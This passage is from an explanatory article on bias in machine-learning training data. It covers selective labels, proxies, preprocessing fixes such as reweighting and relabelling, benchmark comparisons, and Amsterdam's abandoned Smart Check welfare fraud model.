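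An alternative is to train only on patients who had the test. In one simulation by Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and tested the lower-risk group at twice the rate of the higher-risk group. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, and leaving them out raised it to 0.815. But the simulated doctors had no private information about illness, so a tested patient was as likely to be ill as an untested one with the same features. In Rambachan and Roth's model, officers do have private information, so training only on searches overstates risk.

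In real hospitals, testing rates differ by race, but only slightly among comparable patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined about 878,000 visits by Black and White patients to the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered a complete blood count in 69.6 per cent of White patients' visits and 60.5 per cent of Black patients' visits. When the researchers matched each visit by a Black patient to one by a White patient with the same age, sex, complaint and urgency score, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

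Gaps in other tests were similarly small in the matched visits. White patients were more likely to have a blood culture (10.3 per cent against 9.5 per cent), which many definitions of sepsis require. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test (19.3 per cent against 17.2 per cent), which detects heart damage. The results at the Michigan hospital were much the same. A model trained on these records could therefore underestimate the risk of sepsis for Black patients and of heart damage for White patients. Chang and colleagues could not measure any such error, because the true condition of the untested patients is unknown. They also could not tell whether doctors tested one group too little or the other too much.

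### Recovering race or sex from other features

One or two features may be enough to reveal a person's group, as when St George's inferred race from surname and place of birth, but many weak clues can also add up. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and each of nine yes-or-no features is true of 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. One feature identifies a person's group correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the features are otherwise unrelated, going by the majority of three raises this to 78 per cent, and the majority of all nine to 90 per cent, even though no single feature would look suspicious to someone checking the list.

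To measure proxies, Ceccon and colleagues therefore give their second model all the remaining features together. They report its accuracy as an AUC, which here is the probability that the model correctly ranks two random people, one from each group. The AUC ranged from 0.68 for race in a sample of US census records to 0.998 for patients' sex in chest X-rays. A better second model might find more information about group membership in the same data.

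A high figure means that the information is available, but a model won't necessarily use it to anyone's disadvantage. Inferring an applicant's race doesn't help a model predict loan defaults unless race is linked to the label, given the other features. Prejudiced labels create such a link, as in the earlier example of the loan officers, but proxies can also transmit a link that favours the group. Rambachan and Roth point out that a model without access to race can still show bias reversal if the other features reveal race.

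### Injecting the faults one at a time

In existing records, these faults usually occur together, and nobody knows how large each one is. To avoid this problem, Ceccon and colleagues added faults to datasets themselves. They used five tables of data on people or communities and two collections of medical images. They trained three standard kinds of model, including logistic regression, on each table and a neural network on each image collection, all without any correction for fairness.

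They removed 0, 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In separate runs, they changed the same percentages of that group's positive labels to negative. A positive label means the favourable outcome, such as good credit, or, in the medical data, a disease that needs attention. They repeated each run ten times and always tested on data they had not altered in either way.

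The table shows results for logistic regression and the image networks. All figures except proxy strength are percentage-point gaps between the two groups' true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies. A larger gap is worse for the disadvantaged group.

| Dataset, what the model predicts, and groups compared | Proxy strength (AUC) | No added fault | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
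|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult: income above $50,000, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas: no reoffence within two years, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime: low violent crime in a community, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables: in employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German: good credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
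| NIH: disease in a chest X-ray, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: tumour in a skin photograph, by skin tone | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group made the gap significantly larger in only two of the eight comparisons, both between men and women. But the harm can still be serious. In the income data, logistic regression identified 53 per cent of high-earning women when trained on both sexes and 41 per cent when trained only on men. For a random forest, another kind of model, the figure fell from 54 to 34 per cent. Keeping a small number of examples prevented most of this harm. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group instead of all of it, none of the gaps in the table changed by more than three points.

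In the comparison by marital status, removing unmarried people from the training data *reduced* the gap. A likely reason is that only 7 per cent of them had high incomes, compared with 45 per cent of married people. A model trained without unmarried people cannot learn to associate being unmarried with low income.

Changing the labels did far more damage, especially where proxies were strong. After Ceccon and colleagues changed all the positive labels for women in the income data to negative, the model identified 5 per cent of high-earning women instead of 53 per cent. The figure for men fell only from 61 to 60 per cent. The other features predicted sex so well that the model could apply the false labels to women alone.

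In the Compas data on US defendants, label bias made the model much worse for both Black and White people, even though the gap between their true positive rates fell slightly, from 17 points to 15. The rate fell from 68 per cent to about 7 per cent for Black defendants, whose labels were wrong, and from 85 to 22 per cent for White defendants, whose labels were right. Proxies for race were weak, so the model could not easily tell the groups apart and spread the effect of the false labels over both.

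*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar test on image data that supports the link between proxies and label bias. The test compared models trained on correct labels with models trained after 25 per cent of one group's positive labels were changed to negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly in datasets where the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9. Above that level, the better a model could predict group membership, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

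Adding more people from a disadvantaged group can be harmful if their labels are biased. In six of the eight comparisons with 20 per cent of the labels changed, Ceccon and colleagues found a smaller gap when they left the group out entirely than when they included it. But most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and only the 13-point difference for marital status was clearly larger.

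These experiments are good evidence that wrong labels can matter more than missing people, but they do not show that representation is unimportant. Some groups were already scarce in the original data. People with very dark skin made up only 14 per cent of the skin photographs, so removing them shows the effect of losing a small group, not the benefit of a balanced collection. The test data were also random samples of the original datasets, so they contained any prejudice already there. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to excuse neglect of inclusion. They recommend that developers with little reliable data on a disadvantaged group use it first to test the model, since a few hundred good records may be enough to reveal a gap even though they are too few to close it.

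In tests of removing proxies, dropping the feature most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the gaps between married and unmarried people in the income data. Dropping the feature most closely tied to race made almost no difference in the employment data, where proxies were weak.

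## Reweighting, relabelling and resampling past records

The simplest remedy for biased records is to delete the column that states each person's race or sex, but this often fails because a model can recover the missing information from proxies. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured the effect of this deletion on four datasets. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of questions about their features, with and without the protected attribute. The table gives the selection-rate gap in percentage points, where "selected" means that the model predicts the favourable outcome.

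| Dataset, favourable outcome and groups compared | Gap with the protected attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit: good credit risk, by age | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census Income: income above $50,000, by sex | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes: low violent crime, by share of Black residents | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census of 2001: high-level occupation, by sex | 34.91 | 17.92 |

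In the Census Income data, deleting sex made the gap slightly wider. The remaining columns included family role, with values such as "husband" and "wife", which still revealed the sex of most married people. In the Dutch data the gap halved, which suggests that the other features were weaker proxies for sex, but almost 18 points remained. Kamiran and Calders call discrimination through such proxies the redlining effect, after the US lenders who refused mortgages in mostly minority neighbourhoods.

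Deleting the features that correlated most with the protected attribute, one after another, shrank the gap but also reduced accuracy, because a proxy can carry information needed for accurate predictions. Nearly all the proposed methods gave a better combination of gap and accuracy. These methods use the protected attribute to correct the training data, but the finished model can assess new applicants without it.

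### Correcting the records of ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods with an invented company that accepted four of five men and two of five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The score in the table is each applicant's chance of acceptance, as estimated by a model trained on the same ten records. The last column gives the weights used in reweighting.

| Sex | Origin | Job sought | Decision | Score | Weight |
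|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | Board | Accepted | 98% | 0.75 |
| Man | Native | Board | Accepted | 98% | 0.75 |
| Man | Native | Board | Accepted | 89% | 0.75 |
| Man | Non-native | Healthcare | Accepted | 69% | 0.75 |
| Man | Non-native | Healthcare | Rejected | 30% | 2 |
| Woman | Native | Board | Accepted | 93% | 1.5 |
| Woman | Native | Healthcare | Accepted | 76% | 1.5 |
| Woman | Native | Education | Rejected | 40% | 0.67 |
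| Woman | Non-native | Education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 |
| Woman | Non-native | Education | Rejected | 2% | 0.67 |

**Relabelling**, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes some rejected women to "accepted" and the same number of accepted men to "rejected". The number of swaps needed is

M = gap × (women × men) ÷ all applicants = 0.4 × (5 × 5) ÷ 10 = 1

The method swaps the labels of the rejected woman with the highest score (40 per cent) and the accepted man with the lowest (69 per cent). These are the borderline cases, so changing them should do the least damage to accuracy. One swap is enough to close the gap because it raises the number of women accepted from two of five to three of five and lowers the number of men accepted from four of five to three of five.

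**Reweighting** leaves every label as it is but changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for a given combination of sex and decision is

W = expected share ÷ observed share

The expected share is the share the combination would have if sex and decision were unrelated. Women make up 50 per cent of the applicants, and 60 per cent of applicants were accepted, so the expected share of accepted women is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. Their actual share is 20 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for accepted men and 2 for the rejected man.

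With these weights, the two accepted women count as 3 people and the three rejected women as 2, so the women's acceptance rate is 60 per cent. The four accepted men also count as 3 and the one rejected man as 2, so the men's rate is the same. During training, a mistake about the rejected man adds three times as much to the total error as a mistake about a rejected woman. The method therefore relies heavily on records of rare combinations of sex and outcome, so one odd or incorrect record among them can have a large effect.

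**Resampling** is for training programs that cannot handle weights. It copies some records and drops others until each combination of sex and outcome has its expected size, here three accepted and two rejected applicants of each sex. Uniform resampling chooses the records at random within each combination. Preferential resampling copies and drops borderline cases first. In this example it would copy the accepted woman who scored 76 per cent and the rejected man, and drop the rejected woman who scored 40 per cent and the accepted man who scored 69 per cent.

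Correcting the records for sex bias can increase bias on another attribute. The company originally accepted five of six natives and one of four non-natives. Relabelling changes a native woman's record to accepted and the only accepted non-native's to rejected, so the new records show all six natives as accepted and all four non-natives as rejected. Preferential resampling produces the same result. Reweighting has a smaller effect, but it still widens the gap by origin from 58 to 70 points. Ten records are weak evidence, but *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which reducing bias on one attribute increased it on others.

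### The cost in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on Census Income, a dataset of 48,842 people. They split the data into ten parts and, for each part, trained a model on a corrected version of the other nine and tested it on the unaltered part. With preferential resampling, the decision tree's gap between men and women fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while its accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 per cent. For another model, which gives each person the most common label among the seven most similar people in the training data, the gap fell from 17.93 to 0.11 points.

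The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks. Most people in the data had low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76 per cent of the time and would have no gap. The decision tree lost almost a fifth of its advantage over that useless model.

Relabelling and preferential resampling gave the best results overall. Reweighting and uniform resampling were somewhat behind, although reweighting kept accuracy high. The choice of model also mattered. Kamiran and Calders relabelled the data and tested a model that classifies each person by consulting the records of similar people. When they increased the number of records consulted from 1 to 19, both the model's accuracy and the gap between groups rose. A likely reason is that unchanged labels can outvote a changed one when the model consults several records.

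They also proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when accuracy means agreement with the original labels. Take a model that matches those labels perfectly, and suppose that the total number of favourable decisions must stay the same. The smallest possible loss is then

loss of accuracy = 2 × share of women × share of men × reduction in the gap

For the ten applicants, closing the 40-point gap lowers agreement with the original labels by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 20 points, because the one swap makes two of the ten decisions differ from those labels. Halving the gap would lower agreement by half as much.

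If someone randomly changes an imperfect model's predictions within each group, the expected loss is the same figure multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). For the decision tree on Census Income, this comes to about 4.2 points, but the actual loss with preferential resampling was 1.75. Random changes lose more accuracy than necessary because they often reverse predictions that were almost certainly right. Kamiran and Calders found that if a developer changes the least certain predictions first, the loss starts small and grows faster as the gap closes.

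If past prejudice produced the original labels, some of this "loss" only means that the new decisions agree less with that prejudice. But Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that their methods also remove differences that have a good explanation, as when a car insurer refuses more men than women because more men have had several accidents.

### Changing the features as well

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues repair the features so that nobody can use them to guess a person's group. They leave the labels unchanged. For each numerical feature, they find each person's rank within that person's group, then replace the person's value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution midway between the groups' distributions.

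Their example uses invented scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive a repaired score of 625. The repair keeps the order within each group, but a woman with 500 would receive about 438, almost 190 points lower than the man's repaired score, although their original scores were the same.

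Full repair is likely to reduce accuracy, so Feldman and colleagues also allow partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way. At half strength, the man's 500 would become 562.5 and the woman's 750 would become 687.5. Either version requires knowing every new applicant's group, because their features have to be repaired too. The method works only on features whose values can be ordered, so Feldman and colleagues dropped the others. Because it repairs one feature at a time, combinations of features may still reveal a person's group.

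Optimised preprocessing changes both features and labels. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, use a program to find the random changes that keep the dataset as a whole closest to the original, within two limits. The first limits how far outcomes may differ between groups, and the second limits how much any individual's record may change on average. Without the second limit, the program could meet the first by replacing each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population.

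Calmon, Wei and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 records of US defendants, with a heavy penalty for changing anyone's label to "reoffended". The recorded reoffending rate fell from 59.3 to 40.4 per cent for Black men and from 43.0 to 40.4 per cent for White men. It stayed at 39.3 per cent for Black women and 36.7 per cent for White women. For young Black men who had reoffended, the most common changes were to relabel them as not having reoffended or to move them into an older age group. *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, a short summary of the work, reports that models trained on the altered data had no "major reduction" in accuracy.

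New cases also need random changes to their features before they go into the model, so the model may receive different data for two people with identical records.

### Who gains and who loses

Reweighting is still one of the three most widely used methods, according to a survey that Chen and colleagues cite. They tested it alongside seven others, including methods that change the learning algorithm or the decisions. They used five datasets and four kinds of model, and repeated each test 20 times. The table shows the average effect of reweighting in the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. "Qualified" means a person's original label was favourable.

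| Percentage given the favourable decision | Advantaged group, before | Advantaged group, after | Disadvantaged group, before | Disadvantaged group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48.9 | 44.6 | 34.8 | 38.5 |
| Qualified people | 70.4 | 64.6 | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| Unqualified people | 33.4 | 29.1 | 22.9 | 26.7 |

Reweighting cut the selection-rate gap from about 14 points to 6. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 21 of the 32 tasks and fell significantly in none, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 22 and rose in none. But the model also missed more qualified people in the advantaged group and approved more unqualified people in the disadvantaged group.

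The other seven methods followed the same pattern, which Chen and colleagues describe as "zero-sum". This is expected for reweighting, because the weights equalise the two groups' rates in the training data without changing the overall rate, which stayed at 60 per cent for the ten applicants. If the model's overall rate also stays roughly the same, one group can gain places only if the other loses them.

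Reweighting helped groups less evenly when Chen and colleagues divided people by two attributes at once, such as sex and race. The selection rate of the least favoured of the four groups rose in 6 of 12 tasks and fell in none. The next least favoured group's rate rose in 3 tasks and fell in 3.

Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid the losses by modifying MirrorFair, a method that combines predictions from one model trained on the original data and another trained on an altered copy. They applied it only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. This preserved the disadvantaged group's gains and left overall accuracy about the same, but the selection-rate gap was significantly wider than when MirrorFair was applied to everyone in 16 of the 32 tasks, and narrower in only one.

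The restricted version also raised the total share of favourable decisions by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the full method. A lender with money to spare could approve the extra loans, but a hospital programme with a fixed number of places could not admit extra patients from one group without turning others away.

Corrections can also leave everyone worse off. Chen and colleagues cite studies of image and text models in which some methods narrowed the gap between groups by reducing performance for all of them, especially the advantaged one. They suggest that large models can fit corrected training data almost perfectly but do badly on new cases. However, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that randomly altering training images, a standard technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and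 accuracy on several image datasets. No specialised method was best on all seven datasets, and a carefully tuned ordinary model was often as good.

### Which methods hold up on other data

Some comparisons score the altered data instead of a model's decisions, which can be misleading. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) measured the gap in favourable labels between groups before and after four corrections. Reweighting reduced the gap to zero in all three datasets reported, and feature repair did not change it. Neither result is very informative, because reweighting is designed to eliminate that gap and feature repair doesn't alter the labels. Optimised preprocessing reduced the gap from 19.5 to 5.0 points in the Adult (Census Income) data, but only from 7.5 to 5.2 in the German credit data.

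The fourth method, learned fair representations, re-encodes each person's features to hide their group. It removed the gap in the German data by labelling all 1,000 applicants as good risks. Oldfield and colleagues warn that such extreme changes may make the data unusable. They also trained a model on the reweighted Adult data and found smaller gaps at most decision thresholds, with about the same accuracy as before.

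Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, also found reweighting dependable. They tested bias corrections mainly on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, with random noise added to protect privacy. Reweighting was among the three most reliable methods on their four datasets, especially for closing selection-rate gaps, but it often reduced accuracy noticeably. The other two, which adjust a finished model's decisions, tended to achieve a similar improvement with less loss of accuracy.

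*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared these methods with ones that use large language models to make the predictions and try to reduce bias through the prompt's wording and examples. The conventional methods consistently did better on real tables of data.

Most of this evidence comes from a few familiar datasets. Chen and colleagues used Adult and Compas, for example, as did Angelozzi and Arcolezi. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) point out that the most popular datasets have noisy records, coding mistakes and artificial prediction tasks. They therefore assembled 44 datasets, which gave 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and tested seven methods on all of them.

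No method was consistently the best, and the rankings varied greatly between combinations. Many corrections changed the scores for fairness and accuracy by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Learned fair representations often ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model. For every method, the results depended partly on how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, so the strength of these proxies affects the correction as well as the original bias. Simson and colleagues included feature repair but not reweighting, so the evidence that reweighting works well still comes from a much narrower set of data.

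Reweighting can also fail outright. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, used public data to predict crime rates in the wards of Bristol, England. They compared average prediction error between wards where a particular ethnic or religious group made up a high share of residents and wards where its share was low. This measure differs from the selection-rate gap, and reweighting by group and label does not directly target it. They tried a form of reweighting, copying records from the smaller set of wards, and two methods that add artificial or slightly altered records.

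A correction counted as effective if it reduced the difference in errors by more than 25 per cent. Six results met this standard when the data were split at random into training and test sets, but only three did when the models were trained on the years 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022. In the second test, reweighting one kind of model widened the difference in errors between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents from 14.5 to 20.3 crimes per 1,000 people.

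Bo and colleagues suggest that policy changes and the Covid lockdowns changed the patterns in the data, so a correction fitted to earlier years did not suit the later year. It is unclear from one city's figures how common such failures are. But testing on a later year is closer to real use, because a live system, such as the welfare fraud model that Amsterdam reweighted, always judges cases that are newer than its training data.

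## Amsterdam's attempt to debias a welfare fraud model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because of the national childcare benefits scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

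From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave welfare recipients risk scores and investigated those who scored highest, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that the scores drew on people's mental health history, relationships and languages. The scores were biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

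Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias before anyone's benefits depended on it. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

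### How Smart Check worked

In the ordinary process, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, but it could not refuse benefits. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, states that one employee checked each flag, another investigated if necessary and a third made the final decision.

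The model used 15 features, including past benefits, income, assets, housing and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which might have been a proxy for ethnicity. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

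The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. These records had at least three of the faults described earlier:

- They covered only people whom the city had chosen to investigate, so the labels were selective.
- The label was "worth investigating", and the city admitted that staff could interpret this subjectively.
- More than half the cases had that label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

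The last of these makes the threshold hard to interpret. Suppose that half the training cases deserved investigation, that only 7 per cent of new applications do, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.096 to 1, a chance of roughly 9 per cent. The real figure is uncertain, because the 7 per cent counts the people caseworkers flagged, not everyone who deserved investigation. But a threshold that appears to mean "more likely than not" could in practice correspond to a very low probability.

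### What the first model got wrong

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
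| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Dutch applicants fared worse only on the false discovery rate. The figures imply different base rates, with about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the test counted as worth investigating. Those rates are so far above 7 per cent that the test cases probably did not resemble typical applications.

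The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it believed that an unjustified investigation does real harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw this as a measure more of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable people. The choice is defensible, but it does not protect innocent people in each group equally. With the base rates above, a false positive share of 15 per cent in both groups would mean a false positive rate of about 28 per cent for Dutch applicants and 37 per cent for non-Dutch ones.

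By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which few developers do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. This resembles the "bias reversal" that Rambachan and Roth describe. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women for investigation on weaker suspicions, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would have learned that these groups were safer. It is equally possible that investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, which would have biased the labels themselves.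 Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whom the city consulted, warned about this second risk.

### Reweighting the records

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless it could correct the bias. It reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, using the kind of weights described in the previous section:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
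|---|---|---|
| Labelled worth investigating | More weight | Less weight |
| Labelled not worth investigating | Less weight | More weight |

This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the label, so features that acted as proxies for nationality became less useful for predicting it. On the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equal, as were Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

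The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city later said that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also widened substantially.

Lighthouse Reports calls this last result "mathematically guaranteed" and compares the task to whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. The theorem behind the claim is weaker. It proves that an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures at once if base rates differ, but it does not rule out narrowing the gaps on all of them. For example, if the city had corrected one in ten of the first model's mistakes in each group, chosen at random, the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants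 would have narrowed on all four measures. The false positive rate gap would have fallen from 18.0 to 16.2 percentage points and the false discovery rate gap from 6.3 to 4.8. Reweighting involved a trade-off in Amsterdam, but better features or labels would not necessarily have done so.

### The pilot

Smart Check began scoring live applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

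The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It also failed at its main task of reducing investigations. Their number rose, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. At the end of November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council that he had stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

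### Why the bias reversed

The increase in investigations is the easier result to explain. The ratio of false positives to false negatives was much higher in the pilot than before, which suggests that the threshold was too low. One would expect this from a model trained on data in which half the cases deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would easily fix the problem.

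The reversal between groups is harder to explain, but the reweighting alone cannot account for it. On the earlier data, the same reweighted model had roughly equal false positive shares for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and it still disadvantaged men. Something must have changed between that test and the pilot, and there are several possible explanations.

People who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, so the same features may no longer have indicated the same risks or nationalities. Corrections fitted to earlier years failed in a similar way in the Bristol crime data. The city also seems to have checked its correction on the same applications that had revealed the problem, which would make the pilot the first test on new applications.

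Lighthouse Reports does not say whether the differences between groups in the pilot were statistically significant, so some may be due to chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the ratio would be about the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports also compared several overlapping groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap arose by chance.

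A "false positive" was an applicant whom the model flagged but city staff judged not worth investigating. If staff were more lenient towards women and Dutch applicants, those groups would have more false positives even if the model treated everyone alike. This could explain the reversal only if staff were more lenient in the pilot than in the earlier test. They may have been, since the earlier checks were a separate exercise with nothing at stake for the applicants.

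A low threshold flags many people with middling scores, and groups can differ more in that range than at the top, although the threshold does not by itself favour one nationality. Recalculating the gaps between groups at several thresholds would show how much the choice of threshold mattered.

The published evidence suggests that a badly set threshold caused the extra investigations. It does not show whether the bias reversed because of a change in applicants, chance, or inconsistent labels. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help only partly, because it would flag some people whom the reweighted model had passed, and the city may never have checked whether those people deserved investigation.

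### How far the audit can be trusted

Lighthouse Reports had unusually good access to Amsterdam's model. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations examine such systems in actual use. Amsterdam shared the model and its documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists instead wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

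The journalists therefore had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished reports. More seriously, the city could not reproduce some of its work, including the split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though both sets supported the same conclusions.

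The totals covered gender, nationality, age and parenthood separately, so they could not show how the model treated people in more than one of these groups, such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had argued before the pilot that reweighting might help migrants overall while leaving a smaller group among them worse off, and that such a bias would be hard to detect.

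The accounts also differ on whether the pilot allowed the model to be compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated that summer's applicants more fairly.

### Returning to the caseworkers

Some of the people who built Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, though he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. Bodaar concluded that the city should not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

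Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the project was also a choice, because it restored a process that the city's own figures had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Those figures also depend on staff's judgements, so the direction of the caseworkers' bias is less certain than they suggest. But a fair comparison has to be between the model and the process that would replace it. Dutch officials have also been accused of bias in decisions made without Smart Check. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported an internal finding that the fraud unit of the benefits agency UWV punished people with such surnames more often and more harshly.

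Other critics did not think a better model would have solved the problem, even one with equal false positive shares. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other features, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) traces risk profiling to older systems for classifying people and maintaining racial hierarchies, and the organisation wants governments to ban the practice.

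The city has since looked for a way to measure bias among its own staff. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, proposes adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would include people whom neither a caseworker nor a model had picked out. They would therefore give the city an estimate of each group's base rate that does not depend on past suspicions. Smart Check's training data lacked such an estimate. The investigators' judgements would still be subjective, and if few applications had serious errors, the city would need many checks to compare groups reliably.

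## Repairing biased labels and testing the repair

Amsterdam's counts of its model's mistakes were only as reliable as city staff's judgments of the flagged applicants. Any developer with biased labels has the same problem, because accuracy and false positive rates both compare a model's predictions with the labels. These measures can therefore mislead developers about whether a correction worked.

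*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented hiring model. A positive prediction benefits the applicant because it means a "callback", or invitation to interview. A false positive is a callback for someone who should not have had one, so a higher false positive rate for younger applicants means the model favours them.

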